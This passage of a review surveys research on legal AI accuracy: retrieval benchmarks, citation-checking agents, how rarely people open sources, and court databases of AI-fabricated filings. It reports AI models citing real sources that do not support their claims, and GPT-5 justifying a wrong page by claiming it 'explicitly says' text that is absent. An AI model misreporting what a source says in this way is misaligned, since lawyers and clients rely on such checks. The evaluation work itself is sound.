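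LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, objected to the definition, telling LawNext that the researchers had taken a wider view of hallucination than the company did. He said that Lexis+ AI delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations". This promise covers whether the linked document exists, so the *Lopez* answer would meet it and still mislead a lawyer about the law. Pfeifer also pointed out that the company had released a new version in late April, after the test.

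### Legal RAG Bench

Magesh and colleagues could see only the inputs and outputs of commercial tools. For Legal RAG Bench, Butler and Butler built their own systems so that they could change one part at a time. They used 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a manual published by the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia, and wrote 100 questions, each designed to be answerable from one particular passage. They avoided that passage's wording as far as possible so that simple word matching wouldn't find the passage.

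They then combined three embedding models, which search for passages, with two language models, which write the answers. Each of the six combinations answered all 100 questions. For each question, it received yes-or-no scores for correctness and groundedness, as described earlier, and for retrieval accuracy, which records whether the search found the passage the question was written around.

Because Butler and Butler check for hallucinations first, they count an answer that is both wrong and unsupported as a hallucination, even if a failed search caused it. They count a grounded but wrong answer as a retrieval error if the model didn't have the passage it needed, and as a reasoning error if it had the passage but misused it.

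The last column of this table isn't in their paper, but it follows from their figures.

| Language model | Embedding model | Correct | Grounded | Passage found | Grounded but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder | 95% | 95% | 86% | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large | 77% | 96% | 52% | 19–23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 75% | 92% | 53% | 17–25% |
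| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder | 93% | 97% | 86% | 4–7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large | 76% | 87% | 52% | 11–24% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 73% | 82% | 53% | 9–27% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the second row of the table, has the second-highest groundedness score but got 23 of the 100 questions wrong. Only four of its answers lacked support in the passages, so at least 19 of the wrong answers were grounded. A perfect detector of unsupported text would have caught at most four of the 23 mistakes.

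Better search reduces the number of grounded but wrong answers. With Kanon 2 Embedder, the same language model had at most five. Changing the embedding model had a large and statistically clear effect on correctness, while changing the language model had no detectable effect. The language model did affect groundedness. GPT-5.2 scored nine or ten points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the two weaker embedding models, and about the same with Kanon 2. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 is more likely to invent things when it receives irrelevant passages.

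The systems also got many answers right without the expected passage. In the second row, the search found that passage for 52 questions, but 77 answers were correct, so at least 25 correct answers came from other passages or from the model's memory.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Butler and Butler's company sells Kanon 2 Embedder, which clearly performed best. GPT-5.2 was both the grader and one of the two models tested. Butler and Butler's own internal review found its grades 99% accurate. All the questions come from one manual on the criminal law of one Australian state. An orderly explanation of the law is much easier to search than a database of judgments in which courts distinguish, criticise and overrule other decisions.

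*CanLegalRAGBench* tested Kanon 2 on Canadian judgments and found it slightly worse than the general-purpose embedding models, so Butler and Butler's ranking of products may not hold outside their manual. The paper gives more support to their general finding that search quality matters a lot. When language models received the right judgments, the expert's answer supported 58% to 63% of the models' claims, compared with 42% to 49% when the models had to rely on a search.

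### Counting claims instead of answers

The Canadian figures are percentages of claims because the researchers split each answer into individual claims and checked each one. This avoids the problem with Westlaw's long answers, where one error makes a whole 350-word answer count as wrong. A language model wrote the benchmark's 532 questions from real cases, and law students and a paralegal supplied the reference answers. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Qwen 3.5-9B and Gemma 4-E4B, so the results don't cover the strongest models of 2026.

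The paper's abstract gives the share of unsupported claims as 8% to 29%, but this range combines two different measurements. An automatic grader marked 23% to 29% of claims as unsupported by the retrieved documents when the system used a normal search, and 20% to 25% as unsupported even when it was given the right judgments. The researchers then read 25 of the unsupported claims from each setting. In the search setting, about 40% were real hallucinations, and the rest were reasonable syntheses worded too differently from the original for the grader to recognise. The 8% is 40% of the lowest rate, 20%. The 29% is the highest rate and assumes that every unsupported claim was a hallucination.

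The low end of the published range is therefore poorly supported. Ten claims out of 25 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 59%. In the other sample, where the model had the right judgments, 58% of the unsupported claims were hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and a confusion of "shall not" with "may not". Applying each sample's share to the model it came from gives rates of about 9% and 12%, which are probably better estimates for those two models than either end of the range.

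Contrary to the researchers' expectations, their experts took longer per question to review the retrieved documents than to research the original answers. This complicates the idea that checking is quicker than finding. Reviewing the results of three search methods took over an hour per question, while the original research had taken two to three hours for a batch of eight. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the questions in a batch were variations on a single case, which made the original work faster. But sorting through documents that might be relevant is clearly a different task from reading one paragraph that a pinpoint citation leads to.

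In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) apply the same idea to legislation. Their benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 questions on the EU's data protection regulation (in English) and Luxembourg's civil code (in French). GPT-4 generated the questions and answers, and a legal expert validated them. They tested eight systems, each pairing a keyword search or an embedding model with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B or Mixtral-8x7B.

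The share of claims that were wrong and had no support in the passages ran from 1.2%, for GPT-5 on the French questions, to 17.9% for the much smaller Llama model. Most of the other wrong claims came from relevant passages. With GPT-5 and keyword search on the English questions, the claims divided as follows:

- 49.6% matched the reference answer.
- 47.5% did not match it, but came from a passage that was relevant to the question.
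- 1.4% did not match it and came from an irrelevant passage.
- 1.5% did not match it and had no support in any passage.

Das and colleagues conclude that the models are more likely to misinterpret or over-generalise a relevant text than to make something up. This may well be right, but the 47.5% figure doesn't prove it, because their method counts a claim as incorrect whenever the reference answer doesn't entail it. A true statement about a neighbouring provision therefore counts the same as a misreading, and a model that writes more than the expert did will score badly even if everything it writes is true.

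On the English material, the expert disagreed with about 15% of the claims that the automatic checker judged to be supported, and the checker missed about a quarter of the claims that really were supported. It was especially bad at detecting claims that contradicted their source, finding one of seven in English and eight of 24 in French. The gap between 47.5% and 1.5% is much too large for these mistakes to explain, but small differences between the systems don't mean much.

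### More recent scores

Newer tests cover stronger models, but few measure support separately from correctness. The best one for legal research is *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. *VLAIR* compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

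The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. These are average marks with partial credit, so they don't mean that one answer in five was wrong. On the overall score, which also covers sources and presentation, the four AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers gave shorter answers that left out parts of the reference answer, but they received fewer zeros. All but one of the participants did significantly worse on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

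The legal products differed from ChatGPT in their sources, scoring six points higher on average for citing relevant and valid authority. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment or statute, it reported this and answered from its own knowledge, and the graders sometimes gave it partial credit. A lawyer would have to research such an answer again before using it.

These scores may make the industry look better than it is, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that vLex withdrew its product, Vincent AI, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. All the answers date from July 2025, so the report covers none of the models released in 2026.

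Most of the scores for those models come from other tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first on 1 October 2026, with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks, most of which give the model the text it needs. Butler and Butler dismiss most of its content as fairly trivial classification. A high score is some evidence that a model can read a clause correctly, but very little evidence that it can find and cite the right case.

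In July, Harvey (2026), which sells AI software to law firms, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on the company's BigLaw Bench but only 2.5% on its Legal Agent Benchmark, where a task counts only if the model meets every requirement. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the scoring method alone could produce a gap this large. A model that meets each requirement 92.7% of the time, independently, would complete a task with 50 requirements only about 2% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring is more relevant for a brief that has to be right throughout.

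The widest recent test concerns people without a lawyer. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reports that Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures ran 23 AI systems through 252 simulated conversations about civil legal problems in six American states. An automatic grader scored the systems against rubrics written by experts. Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.37%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.94%, a difference within the margin of error. No system reached the 80% that Vals AI had set as the threshold for a dependable first contact. The systems met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of the criteria for naming a specific local service that could help.

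None of these 2026 scores measures how often a citation supports the sentence it is attached to. Some evaluators treat this as a separate question. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, an outside test of Singapore's LawNet AI, concluded that evaluators of a legal question-answering system need to look at faithfulness, citations and completeness as well as correctness.

### Misused sources and invented ones

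In tools that retrieve documents before answering, the main problem now seems to be answers that are based on a real source but get the law wrong. The clearest evidence comes from Legal RAG Bench. With the two weaker embedding models, at least 17% and 19% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were grounded but wrong, while only 8% and 4% were ungrounded. GPT-5.2's results with the same embedding models are less decisive, because the share of answers that were grounded but wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 27%, while 13% to 18% were ungrounded.

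Researchers disagree about why legal AI tools give wrong or unsupported answers. Butler and Butler mainly blame the search, while Das and colleagues blame how models interpret relevant passages. Magesh and colleagues found both problems. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. A buyer can't assume that a bigger database or a stronger language model will fix a particular tool without knowing which of these problems it has.

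Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions that involve material fabricated by AI, most of them in cases where people represented themselves. Many of these people probably used general chatbots, which can answer without consulting a legal database. Hicks describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to "arguments that quietly hurt the client", but the database covers only fabrications, so it can't show how common those harmful arguments are.

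## How well do people and software catch the mistakes?

In the example with two tools, Tool B is safer than Tool A only if reviewers catch more than about 67% of its mistakes. Researchers have measured how close software comes to that figure, mostly by planting errors in real legal documents. There is much less evidence about people, and very little about lawyers. The results depend heavily on the type of mistake. A database search will usually expose a case that doesn't exist, but someone has to read the cited page to find out whether it supports a sentence.

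### Do newer models still invent cases?

Before testing any checkers, Liu and colleagues looked at how many citations ChatGPT invents. They collected court filings that contained AI fabrications, worked out 92 prompts that could have produced similar documents, and gave the prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 to late 2025. Each version was the default for free users at the time, so a self-represented litigant could easily have used it.

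The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its volume and page number. One citation was to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The hallucination rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If each citation is equally likely to be bad, a document with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the 1.23% rate, and about a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate.

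Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less well known. Other decisions had cited the median case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, but for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. A reviewer therefore has more citations to check and will recognise fewer of them.

The experiment doesn't cover any model released in 2026, and tools that retrieve real cases from a database should invent fewer citations. It does show that invented citations didn't steadily disappear as models improved, contrary to what many people expected.

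### Five kinds of planted errors

To test whether software can find bad citations, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They planted errors in half of the excerpts. They also added 300 short statements from an earlier study in which language models had described the main ruling of a case. Only 42 of these statements were right. The 1,300 passages contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which are faulty.

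The researchers ran several models as agents on 390 of the excerpts. An agent works in steps and chooses each one, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or reading part of an opinion. Each agent had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table gives the detection rates for two of the agents.

| Type of mistake | What the excerpt contains | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | An impossible reference, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100% | 100% |
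| Wrong case name | The name of one real case with the volume and page of another | 100% | 100% |
| Misquotation | A real quotation with one or two words swapped for synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misstated ruling | A false description of what the court decided | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| Wrong pinpoint | The right case but the wrong page, such as 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 18.9% |

The planted citations behind the perfect scores in the first row were easier to catch than the ones a language model usually invents. To make sure the citations were false, the researchers used names of law reports that don't exist. A language model usually places an invented case in a real series with a plausible volume number, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, so the checker can't reject it on sight.

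Gemini also achieved its perfect score partly by flagging too many genuine citations as hallucinated. Of the 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find, Gemini flagged 65.9%, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 in other ways, for example by finding another opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

Wrong pinpoints were the hardest type for GPT-5, partly because it often lacked the page numbers. About 20% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no pagination. The test contained relatively few wrong pinpoints, so GPT-5's 52.8% has a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

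The agents also found more than ten errors that nobody had planted, in briefs that lawyers wrote years before ChatGPT. These included a misspelled case name ("Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*) and a quotation with the wrong words. This suggests that such a check could be useful for any brief, whether or not AI helped write it.

### The cost of false alarms

A checker that flagged every citation would catch every mistake and be useless. Liu and colleagues therefore report three figures for each system:

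- Recall is another name for the detection rate.
- Precision is the share of its flags that point to a real mistake.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.

Unlike the false alarm rate, precision depends on how many mistakes the document contains.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
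| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, has the best F1 score, but F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, and a lawyer may not want to. For every 100 mistakes, GPT-5 catches about 84 and raises roughly 122 false alarms, while Claude Code catches 63 and raises about 20. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, a lawyer using GPT-5 would spend an extra 17 hours on them, or about 48 minutes for each additional mistake found. That is probably a good use of time for a brief that is about to go to court, but Claude Code may be the better choice for an internal memo.

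False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than these figures suggest. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, a much higher share than in most lawyers' briefs. With fewer bad citations to find, a larger share of the flags would be false.

Length is another difficulty. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, even though the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

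### The right case but the wrong page

Liu and colleagues' agents had to find the cited page before they could judge it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, instead gave the model the text of the cited page and the paragraph that cites it. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether the page supports the claim, and explain why.

Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, started with about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and kept those that offer a case as direct support for a legal rule. He then altered some of them in one of three ways. The easiest change to catch was swapping in a case from an unrelated document. A harder one was swapping in another case from the same document, which would usually concern similar law. The hardest was changing only the page number, so that the citation pointed to the wrong page of the right case.

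Verma tested 14 configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document but only 37% to 61% of the changed pages. In briefs, they caught 52% to 83% of the changed pages. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, so that a wrong page stands out more, but he didn't test this explanation.

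In one case that GPT-5 missed, a sentence quoted a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", and the correct page was 364. Verma changed this to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the new citation and wrongly claimed that the page "explicitly says" something very similar to the quotation.

In about two-thirds of the changed pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation referred to an express statement that wasn't on the page. Most of the hardest examples included a quotation, and when GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of them. The models seem to have accepted pages because they concerned the right dispute or area of law, without checking the particular claim.

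Verma then rewrote the prompt to tell the models to look for quoted words on the page and ignore mere similarity of topic. This table shows the effect on changed pages in court opinions.

| Model | Caught, original prompt | False alarms | Caught, stricter prompt | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
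| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models flag more citations of every kind, without making them better at telling good citations from bad. This fits GPT-4o, which flagged half of the genuine citations with that prompt. It seems too negative for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the changed pages while raising one more false alarm per 100 genuine citations.

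When most citations are sound, even a modest false alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose a brief has 50 citations and two of them point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs with the original prompt, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort would have an 82.0% chance of catching each wrong page, but would also flag about seven of the 48 good citations (14.4%). The lawyer would have to check eight or nine pages to find, on average, fewer than two mistakes, which is still far less work than checking all 50.

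### How software compares with the 67% threshold

GPT-5's overall detection rate of 84.4% is well above the break-even figure of 67%, and Claude Code's 62.8% is just below it. On changed pages in court opinions, none of Verma's 14 configurations reached 67% with the original prompt, but seven did with the stricter prompt. On briefs, eight passed 67% with the original prompt.

A checker's overall detection rate depends on the mix of mistakes in the test. If a checker catches every invented case but only half of the real cases that don't support the claim, it catches more than 67% of all mistakes only when these unsupported citations make up less than two-thirds of the total. In tools that retrieve documents, the main problem seems to be misused sources, so a detection rate based largely on invented cases will be too high for those tools. Neither test includes omissions, which leave nothing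 in the text to check.

However, a wrong page number is usually less serious than a misstated ruling. In both studies, the original claim was generally true and the citation still named the right case. A reader who turned to page 371 and found a discussion of casinos could look through the rest of the opinion and find the support on page 364. Changing the page number tests whether the checker compares the claim with the text. Poor results suggest that software may also miss more harmful errors, but they don't directly measure how often it does.

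Tests with planted errors may also understate what the models can do. Some of Verma's changed pages may happen to support the claim, so a model that correctly accepted the citation would be marked wrong. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to label 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended answers. Their labels matched the intended answers 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

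Those agreement rates are also some of the only evidence of how well people with legal training do this task. The samples are tiny, and because they mix genuine citations with altered ones, the percentages aren't detection rates. But agreement remained high for changed pages, the type the models did worst on. This suggests that people with legal training can usually tell whether a page supports a claim if someone gives them the page and asks. It doesn't show whether they would open the page on their own, which is the bigger question.

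### Do people open the sources?

People and software mostly don't catch the mistakes, at least outside law. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, undergraduates hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found an even lower rate among 303 people recruited online, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions.

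The participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. The researchers tracked checks by mouse, and hovering over a citation was enough to display its web address, so some of these checks may have been very superficial. Fewer than half of the people who saw citations (83 of 197) ever checked one.

Participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no further than one. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, so they noticed citation quality to some extent. But they still trusted answers with random links more than answers with no citations. Li and Aral's larger experiment also found that links increased trust whether or not they were valid.

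If readers check only one in ten cited answers, they will catch only about 10% of the errors even if they judge those answers perfectly, unless they are good at choosing which ones to check. At that rate, Tool B would leave 10.8% of its answers wrong and uncaught, compared with 4% for Tool A.

Lawyers have more at stake than students, but warning them about AI's mistakes may not be enough to make them check its work. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics. Some of those warned said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included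 to imitate a real deadline.

Liu and colleagues list several recent cases in which attorneys told a court they hadn't checked AI-generated citations carefully because they were short of time.

### What is known about lawyers and law students

The research on people with legal training consists mainly of surveys and personal accounts. In John and colleagues' survey of 380 law students, 42.1% said they had come across AI-generated fake cases several times, 36.8% occasionally and 21.1% never. Students who had seen fake cases several times rated their own habit of checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

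Coming across a fake case may teach people to check, but the survey can't show this, because students who check more will also find more fakes. Some of the students who reported never seeing a fake case may have seen one without realising. The scores are also based on the students' own descriptions of their habits, and nobody tested whether they could find a mistake.

People can miss mistakes even when they make an effort to check. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, an Australian who marked law students' assignments says they missed several plausible inaccuracies at first, and found them only after spending several hours on each assignment comparing the claims with the sources. The article uses the term "verification drift" for the way busy lawyers may come to accept AI output at face value because checking it is so tiring.

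In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, also found misleading summaries harder to notice than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking an AI research tool from Westlaw or LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts disagree and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions. The lawyer had read the case and said it didn't match that description. We can't tell from an interview how many of their colleagues would also have read it.

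Two controlled experiments with law students studied how well people work with AI, but not how well they catch its mistakes. *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with AI tools, one of which retrieves legal sources. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses another trial, in which students who used AI early in a task did better later, even without it. A study of detection would give lawyers a set of answers with known mistakes and count how many of those mistakes they found.

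Williams says researchers have measured reliance this way for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. The method requires measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to notice. There is therefore no good estimate of a practising lawyer's detection rate for any of the five types of mistakes in Liu and colleagues' test. It is also unknown whether lawyers who review a tool like B would reach 67%.

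Combining people with software could help if the two checks are independent. If software catches 60% of the wrong pinpoints and a lawyer catches half of the rest, together they catch 80%. But if the lawyer only reads the software's explanation of why a citation is fine, the second check would add very little, and the lawyer might end up more confident in the mistake. When GPT-5 missed a changed page, its explanation usually included an invented statement about what the page said.

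### What court records can show

Without experiments on lawyers, the best evidence of what happens in practice comes from court decisions. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the public database that Hicks cites. The entries typically involve fake citations, but some involve other hallucinated arguments. Verma takes one example from the database, a filing that correctly cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributes to it a quotation that is not in the opinion.

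Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company's blog, reported in October that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed (about 68%) were American. That share is better evidence of access to court records than of which country's lawyers are most careless.

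The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200, although Charlotin may still find older cases. He mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. He doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

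Liu and colleagues wrote in June that filings with hallucinated citations were "growing steadily". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues plotted a cumulative total, which can never fall, and most of the decline came after they had collected their data. The accounts do disagree about the cause, since Liu and colleagues' experiment found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than some older models.

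The trend may also differ between countries. National Magazine (2026) reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and 13 April 2026. Seven of those decisions came in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026. In about a quarter of the 138, the court neither found nor presumed that AI was responsible.

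*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more mistakes. To compare the groups, we would need to know how many filings each prepared with AI. Judges may also look more closely at citations from people who represent themselves.

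### Why a list of caught errors can't show how many were missed

Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. A case appears there only if somebody notices the mistake after filing, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. The database therefore leaves out mistakes that lawyers caught before filing, as well as the worst failures of checking, the mistakes that nobody ever noticed.

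The list includes only the filings with hallucinated material that courts notice and write about, so it can't show how many there are in total. The 376 cases in the third quarter would imply about 470 such filings if the list includes 80% of them, and about 4,700 if it includes only 8%. Fabrications may have become 19% rarer when the count fell from 462 to 376, or courts may have caught or written up 19% fewer of them.

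The amount of AI-written text in court has grown. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by AI-text detectors rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If that is approximately right, a fall in the number of caught errors is good evidence that AI now produces fewer obvious fakes per filing, unless courts have become much worse at spotting them. The fall is weak evidence that AI misreads fewer cases per filing, because a clerk who looks up a citation and finds a real case may not read it.

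Even opposing lawyers, who have a strong reason to check, can miss a fabricated case. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal that Verma discusses, the other side apparently learned of the fake citations only after the court raised them.

When an opponent catches a mistake, the correction may not go far enough. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. It removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to object again.

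To estimate how many mistakes nobody catches, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those that drew no complaints. Yin (2026) did a similar audit for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals' publication processes had caught only a fraction of these errors.

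## When does an answer with a real source still mislead?

Yin's audit could establish only whether each cited work exists. In law, a source can exist, concern the right subject and contain the quoted words, and an answer based on it can still be wrong. This is the best objection to valuing groundedness, because checking such a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A reader who checks a wrong appeal deadline against Rule 4(a)(1)(A) and sees only the 30-day limit has more reason to believe it than one who never looked.

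Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026 (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the claim. Some of those matters may also involve invented cases. The true share could be higher, because a court that finds a real case at the cited page may not check whether it supports the claim.

### The conditions for legal warrant

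Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging legal answers by warrant, a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. As in the appeal-deadline example, a claim is warranted only if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the relevant date and has the legal status the answer gives it.

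A groundedness score usually compares only the claim and the cited text. Warrant also depends on the context, so the same sentence with the same citation can be warranted for one client but not for another.

The test covers only "consequential" claims, meaning those that could change what the user does. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, but "deadlines vary, so check the local rules" usually isn't.

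Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail. Some of the examples below come from their paper.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | A lawyer cites a case that ChatGPT invented, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. |
| Attribution | A tool gives an exact deadline and cites an agency's FAQ that discusses appeals only in general terms. |
| Authority status | A tool quotes a dissenting judge as if the court had agreed. |
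| Jurisdiction | A tool presents a California trial court's order as controlling in a housing dispute in British Columbia. |
| Temporality | A tool applies the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. |
| Procedural posture | A tool explains what a party must prove at trial to someone who has already lost and wants to appeal. |
| False-premise compliance | A user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case, and the tool makes up a reason. |
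| Epistemic overreach | A tool gives a tenant a 30-day deadline without knowing where the tenant lives. |

A search for the citation reliably exposes only the first of these. In the next five, the source can be genuine and on topic.

Partial support is especially easy to miss. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days", but not "your appeal is due in 30 days". A grader who compares the citation with the first statement will pass the answer, although the user will act on the second.

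### A pilot with hand-written answers

To see whether graders could apply these labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three short answers to each. One answer gave the general rule, one refused to help, and one gave only what the authority supported and stated the conditions. They extracted 42 claim-authority pairs from the 18 answers and labelled them. They also judged whether each answer was a suitable response to the prompt. A suitable response could answer the question, narrow the claim, ask for facts, warn, correct a premise or abstain.

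These results come from counting the labels in the paper's appendix by answer. The paper's warrant rate has a different denominator because it uses the 42 pairs.

| Type of answer | Passed existence and relevance | Passed warrant | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed answer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

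The only general rule that passed was the 30-day deadline for an appeal against a private company. The refusals passed on warrant because statements such as "Bankruptcy appeal deadlines are technical" are true but unhelpful. A tool could therefore get a perfect warrant score by refusing every question, so the framework needs a separate score for the response.

The pilot shows that an answer can pass the usual citation checks and still fail on warrant. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because no AI system wrote the answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz chose prompts where a general rule would not hold, wrote answers that applied the rule anyway, and graded them. The five failures out of six result from this design.

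The perfect scores for existence also don't show that every answer cited a real source. Two of the general-rule answers, one about Justice Ginsburg and one about the tenant, name no source and passed because they contained no fabricated one.

Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge most of this. They call for a test on real outputs and accept that their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed the verdict on those outputs.

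### When the right authority is missing

Demir's experiment gives some evidence about real models. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from American opinions that cite an earlier case. For each excerpt, the model has to pick the earlier case's holding (what the case decided) from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 items, and in 1,670 of them he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

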